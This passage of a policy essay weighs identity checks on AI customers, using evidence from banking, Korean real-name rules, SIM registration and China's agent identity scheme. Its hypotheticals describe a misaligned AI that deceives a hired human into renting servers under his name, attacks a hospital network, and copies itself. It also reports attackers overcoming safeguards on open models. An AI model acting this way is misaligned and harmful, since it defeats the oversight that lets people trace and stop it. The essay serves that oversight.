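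### A human who lends a name

Even that rule could not keep out an AI with a human helper. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that people may help an agent at any stage because it has persuaded or paid them, or because they like the idea of AIs running free. The essay mentions a project whose creator set out to release self-replicating agents. People like that would pass an identity check under their own names.

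A willing helper knows what they are doing, so the case begins to resemble misuse, and the usual arguments for screening and liability apply. A provider might recognise the helper's name from an earlier incident. Helpers can also expect to be held responsible for what the AI does, which should deter some of them, though perhaps not those who act from conviction.

Identity checks have more difficulty with helpers who have been deceived. For example, an AI posing as an employer might hire the shop owner's nephew through an advertisement for part-time work. It contacts him only by email and pays him $200 a month to rent two machines in his own name for what he believes is a weather forecasting company. He is American, his passport is genuine, and he describes the purpose of the account as he understands it.

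The nephew would pass every check in the table, and probably a live video call too. The provider would do better to ask him questions that an honest front man can't answer, such as who owns the forecasting company and when he last met them. His failure to answer wouldn't prove that an AI was involved, since human criminals use the same arrangement to move money through other people's bank accounts, but it would be a good reason to hold the order until someone from the company appeared.

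If the provider doesn't ask, the check has at least made the AI reveal itself to a person. It had to find the nephew, write to him, pay him and keep him from becoming suspicious. If each person could have only one account, it would have to repeat this for every new one. Some of the people it approached would ignore it, and a few might report it.

The provider also has the nephew's name and telephone number. It can switch off the two machines without his help when they start attacking a hospital's network, but the AI may have other machines elsewhere. The nephew may be able to help trace them, because he has the AI's emails and knows which account it paid him from. He will have strong reason to hand over this information once someone explains what he has been renting.

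## What identity checks cost, and whom they drive away

The provider can find the nephew by name only because it asks its other customers for their names too. Nearly all of them are honest, and most will never run an agent that harms anybody, but they all share the burden of the check.

### What honest customers pay

If the hypothetical provider's million account holders each spend six minutes photographing a passport and their own face, they lose 100,000 hours in total, or about fifty years of full-time work. The checks also cost the provider money. Banking Exchange's *The cost of AML compliance for US banks* reports that American banks in one official study spent an average of $15 on due diligence for each new account, with a range from $5 to $44. At that average, checking a million accounts would cost $15 million, though an AI company might pay less because banks ask for more than a passport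 and a selfie.

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study of eleven banks by the US Government Accountability Office, found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses in 2018 at each of the three smallest banks, and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities was the most expensive part, at 29% of compliance costs on average, according to the study's summary. A rule that made every AI provider check its customers would probably weigh more heavily on small providers too.

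Some honest people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a provider's software can't read or its policy doesn't accept. A provider may also decide that a customer isn't worth the cost of checking. An AI provider that earns $10 a year from a customer, for example, has little reason to spend $15 on checking her. Banks told GAO that they had closed the accounts of some money transmitters, the firms people use to send cash to relatives abroad, because compliance had made those accounts unprofitable, and of others because they had not supplied information the banks needed.

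The documents are also worth stealing. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) recounts how criminals bribed overseas support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2025 and obtained images of customers' identity documents. Coinbase said about 69,000 customers were affected. Later that year the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Geudens, a fierce critic of KYC rules, points out that a customer can replace a stolen password but not a date of birth or a face.

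A provider can reduce this risk by deleting the images soon after the check. To trace an agent's owner a year later, it would usually need to keep only a name and a note that somebody checked the passport, which are less useful to a thief than a scan of the passport.

Lost anonymity is harder to quantify. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and how to leave a violent husband, and some of them would not ask if they had to show a passport first. The nearest measurements come from other settings. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney estimated that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% to 30% after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013. Those readers were presumably worried about the government rather than a company's records, so the figure is only weak evidence that people read less when they think somebody can identify them.

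The last cost is what else the provider could have done with the money. In the earlier example, a passport check prevented about half a misaligned incident a year. At $15 million, that is about $30 million per incident. This figure understates the check's value, because the check also removed 60% of the misuse. But a provider worried mainly about misaligned agents should ask whether spending the same money on testing or monitoring would prevent at least one incident a year, twice as many as the check.

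The money for identity checks might not come out of the testing budget. Attention may be scarcer than money, and a company that the law requires to check passports, but not to test its models, will put the passport checks first. American banks filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996. By 2022 banks and other businesses were filing 3.6 million a year, according to Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*. They can't tell from the available data how much of the rise reflects more fraud and better detection, and how much comes from banks filing low-quality reports to protect themselves.

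### What money-laundering rules cost and recover

Banks have run identity checks for decades, so their results are the obvious place to look for evidence. The harshest assessment, Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), finds that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, and that businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or roughly $100 for each dollar intercepted.

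Other estimates of the share recovered are also low. Judge and Kashyap cite 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol, which was the highest they found. They also cite an annual industry survey that estimated worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022.

The ratio is not conclusive. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so the percentages rely heavily on guesswork. The costs are uncertain too, because banks rarely separate anti-money-laundering costs from other compliance costs. Pol accepts that the data are poor and that the findings can't be definitive. The most serious problem is that seizures are a bad measure of deterrence. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred every launderer would seize nothing, so it would look like a complete failure by Pol's measure.

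One way around this is to look at crime itself. Sproat (2023), in *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?*, attempts this and concludes that the rules cost billions of pounds without significantly reducing drug trafficking or the revenue of organised criminals. Sproat calls the analysis tentative, but it counts against the idea that banks' identity checks deter criminals.

The records look more useful for tracing. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used the banks' reports in investigations. In 2023, the US tax authority's criminal investigators said that the main suspect had a related report on file in more than 83% of the cases they had recommended for prosecution over three years. That doesn't prove the reports solved the cases, since banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 and many people who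 handle large sums will therefore have one on file. Still, Judge and Kashyap conclude that without the system, investigators would spend more and catch fewer criminals.

This is mildly encouraging for checks on AI users, since tracing can work even when the user is innocent and there is no criminal to deter. But a bank's records include the transactions, so an AI provider's records would be comparable only if it kept session logs as well as names.

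### Real names in South Korea

South Korea tried something closer to a check on AI accounts. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment, usually with the number the state assigns each resident. Commenters could still appear under a nickname. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors.

The rule did little to deter abuse. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. The researchers Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti found a larger drop in swearing overall, but hardly any change among the people who commented most.

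Some services and users avoided the rule. In 2009, Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube so that it would not have to check users' identities. Koreans could still post by setting their country to somewhere else.

In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users from the company that ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident numbers. The real-name rule had given websites a legal reason to ask for resident numbers, but they also collected them for other reasons, so the rule was not solely to blame.

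In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. It found no evidence of a meaningful fall in illegal posts. It noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that people without a resident number, such as foreigners, could not take part. It also said the police could find offenders through their IP addresses, without verifying every commenter's name.

The court's last argument is weaker for AI agents. An agent's posts may come from a rented server whose address reveals little about who deployed the agent, so a verified account could help investigators more than it did in Korea. The finding on deterrence is harder to dismiss. Heavy commenters kept swearing even though they knew the website had their names, and an innocent user who doesn't think she is doing anything wrong has even less reason to change her behaviour.

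### Registering SIM cards

More than 150 countries require people to show identification when they buy a prepaid SIM card, mostly in the hope of reducing crime by phone. In 2016 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, said there was no empirical evidence that the requirement directly reduced crime. Operators pay for the checks and would like to see them dropped, but governments have had plenty of time to produce such evidence.

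Mexico's registry of mobile phone users also failed at tracing criminals. The country introduced mandatory registration in 2009 and repealed it about three years later. According to the GSMA, an assessment had shown that the registry did not help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was meant for. People could register by text message, so a kidnapper could easily submit someone else's details. A false entry is worse than no entry because it may lead the police to question the wrong person.

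Stricter checks shut more people out. In April 2022 Nigeria blocked outgoing calls from about 73 million phone lines whose owners had not linked them to a national identity number. Some people own several lines, and some lines probably belonged to criminals, but most must have belonged to ordinary people who had not got round to registering or were unable to.

### Where the customers go

Rules on banks pushed some dirty money elsewhere. Judge and Kashyap describe how American lawmakers first focused on banks, then realised that closer scrutiny might drive laundered money out of the banking system. In 1994 Congress extended the rules to all money services businesses, which include money transmitters, but supervision of them is still far weaker than supervision of banks. Similarly, users who don't want to show a passport to an AI company can go elsewhere.

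She could run an open-weight model on her own computer, and then no provider would have a log of what her agent did. She could also buy access from an unauthorised reseller, who opens or steals accounts with a large provider and passes other people's requests through them. The provider may still log these requests, but under the account the reseller used. If the reseller keeps no records, the requests can be traced only to the reseller or to the owner of a stolen key.

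Attackers are using both routes. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks by people using AI agents. It reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers combine software that security teams use to test their own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and that defenders can easily detect them, though the NCSC warns that this may change if the tools become stealthier.

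Open models are good enough for many of these attackers. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards on older open models, such as DeepSeek's, are easy to overcome, Johnson reports. In one attack, the attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina as the target and asked the model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

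The NCSC's report concerns deliberate attackers and doesn't show that identity checks drove them to open models. The agency stresses that these models are cheap, which would attract attackers even without identity checks. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* suggests that sophisticated attackers may also choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The report is therefore good evidence that people can get capable AI without an identity check, but poor evidence of how many would do so because of one.

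Innocent users have milder reasons to leave. The owner of the garden furniture shop might have read about the Coinbase theft, or her passport might have expired. She might find a website that sells the same model at half price without checking her identity, and not realise that the site is illegal. Her agent would carry the same risk of misbehaviour, but nobody would know how to warn her.

### How a check can make tracing worse

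In the earlier tracing example, investigators could link about 43% of harmful acts to the right account, and an identity check raised the share of accounts with a real name from 50% to 95%. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and the check moves 20 of them to places where they can't be traced.

| Incidents traced, out of 100 | No check | Check, nobody leaves | Check, 20 incidents move |
|---|---|---|---|
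| To an account | 43 | 43 | 35 |
| To a real name, if 50% of accounts already carried one | 22 | 41 | 33 |
| To a real name, if 90% of accounts already carried one | 39 | 41 | 33 |

If half of the customers used to give false names, the check is still worth having for tracing, because investigators reach 33 real names instead of 22. If 90% of customers gave their real names anyway, investigators do worse with the check than without it. In general, a check that raises the share of real names from *a* to *b* helps tracing only if the share of incidents that move elsewhere is less than

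1 − *a*/*b*.

That comes to about 47% when *a* is 0.5 and 5% when *a* is 0.9. For innocent users, *a* is likely to be closer to 0.9, because they have little reason to lie about their names and they pay with bank cards in those names.

The figures in the top row of the table fall as soon as any user leaves. A passport check adds nothing for purposes that need only an account number, such as pausing an agent, so if it drives anyone away, it can only do harm.

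The formula counts incidents rather than customers, so it matters who leaves. If careless people are more likely to be put off by the paperwork, a departing 5% of customers could account for 20% of incidents. But some of those who leave will go to a company that hosts open-weight models and keeps its own logs, and others will use no agent at all. Many businesses would accept a check to keep the best models and customer support.

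### Checks only for powerful agents

A provider can avoid most of these costs by checking only the customers whose agents could do serious damage. Suppose that 5% of the million accounts run agents that can send messages, spend money or change other people's records without asking, and that these accounts cause 80 of the 100 incidents. Checking only these accounts costs $750,000 instead of $15 million. If nobody leaves and half of the accounts already carried real names, investigators trace about 22 incidents to a real name when the provider checks no one, 37 when it checks only these accounts, and 41 when it checks everyone, so the limited checks provide about four-fifths of the gain.

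An identity-check rule can exempt most sensitive conversations, but only if it is based on what the agent can do rather than on the subject of the conversation. A chatbot that answers a question about a rash can't email the patient's employer, so there is little reason to ask who the patient is.

The provider has to tell which agents are powerful. Requests to a model usually list the tools it may use, so the provider can often see that an agent has access to email or a payment system. The provider learns much less from seeing a tool that runs any command on the owner's computer, because the agent could use it to do almost anything. Customers can also add a tool at any time, and the provider would have to ask for identification when they do.

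Companies can also check only flagged accounts, which is how Anthropic described its consumer policy in June, according to SC Media. Few customers then have to hand over a passport. Such a check probably works better on innocent users than on malicious ones, since a shop owner who wants her account back will respond, while a fraudster can abandon the account and open another. It also comes late, because somebody has to notice the agent's behaviour first.

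### China's split between the name and the agent

Another approach is to check everyone but let very few people read the records. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. It uses what the paper calls "split-knowledge binding", in which one government body knows who a person is, another knows which agents that person owns, and neither knows both.

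If the shop owner lived in China and ran her agent under this system, it would work as follows.

1. She opens an application from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. It sends her to an identity service that the Ministry of Public Security runs, which checks her identity and her face.
2. The ministry's service tells the Center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number, but not her name. The number stays the same whenever she deals with the Center. Any other organisation would get a different one, so two organisations can't compare numbers to find out that they have the same customer.
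3. She installs a piece of connecting software beside her agent. The agent has its own cryptographic key, and the Center issues a credential that ties the key to her. She can link further agents without another face check.
4. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, the software produces a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps the proof but can't tell who she is.
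5. If the agent does harm, a legal authority takes the service's record to the Center and compels it to hand over the reference number. The authority then compels the ministry to turn the number into a name.

A company goes through a business registry instead of the ministry's service. China has also begun giving identity codes to AI agents under national standards, apparently as a separate scheme. Officials had issued more than 2,000 by July 2026, according to 每经网's *给"AI"发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

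The split reduces two of the costs, the risk from stolen data and the loss of anonymity. Stealing records from either the Center or the ministry's service wouldn't reveal who owns which agent, because the Center would hold only a list of agents and the service only names. The forum where the shop's agent posted would hold no passports. The shop owner would also stay anonymous to every company her agent dealt with, which matters to a small business that doesn't want each platform to build a file on it.

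The state could identify her. Both bodies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that only law and procedure, not any technical barrier, stop an authority with power over both from combining their records, for one person or for everybody. Each body may log its own step, but no overseer can currently join the two logs to see who has been identified, and the person concerned gets no notice. He and colleagues concede that a scheme in which several organisations had to contribute part of a cryptographic key would resist abuse better. They chose the existing arrangement because the ministry's service already worked that way, and a cryptographic scheme would have required rebuilding it.

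He and colleagues argue that nobody should deploy such a system where the courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, and they decline to say whether China meets this condition. They built the system or work for institutions that operate or support it. They wrote their account before the launch, so it contains no evidence of how often anyone uses the tracing procedure or how well it works.

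Several other weaknesses bear directly on misaligned agents:

- The proof covers only what passes through the connecting software. Linking an agent is voluntary, and a service that doesn't ask for proof gets none. An agent that harasses a customer from the shop's ordinary email account would leave no record in the system.
- An agent can create others that share its key. The records then lead to the group but don't show which of its members did the harm.
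- A person can pass the face check once and link any number of agents. The nephew could rent out his identity this way, and He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people, as with earlier real-name rules.
- A forum can block one agent but can't recognise the next one from the same owner. The Center can cut off all of an owner's agents without learning her name, but it is supposed to do so only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, and the rules for appeals are unsettled.

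The victim, a former customer, has the most to complain about, because neither the victim nor the forum can look up who wrote the posts. The name stays hidden unless the victim persuades the police to start a case, and they may have little interest in a quarrel about garden furniture. He and colleagues accept this in order to keep names from companies that might exploit them.

Two legal demands are a slow and excessive way to reach an innocent owner, who would probably stop the agent if somebody told her about the problem. Each agent has a public address, but messages sent there go to the agent. A second address could forward complaints to the owner without revealing her name. The former customer could then reach her on the first evening, and the police would need her name only if she ignored him.
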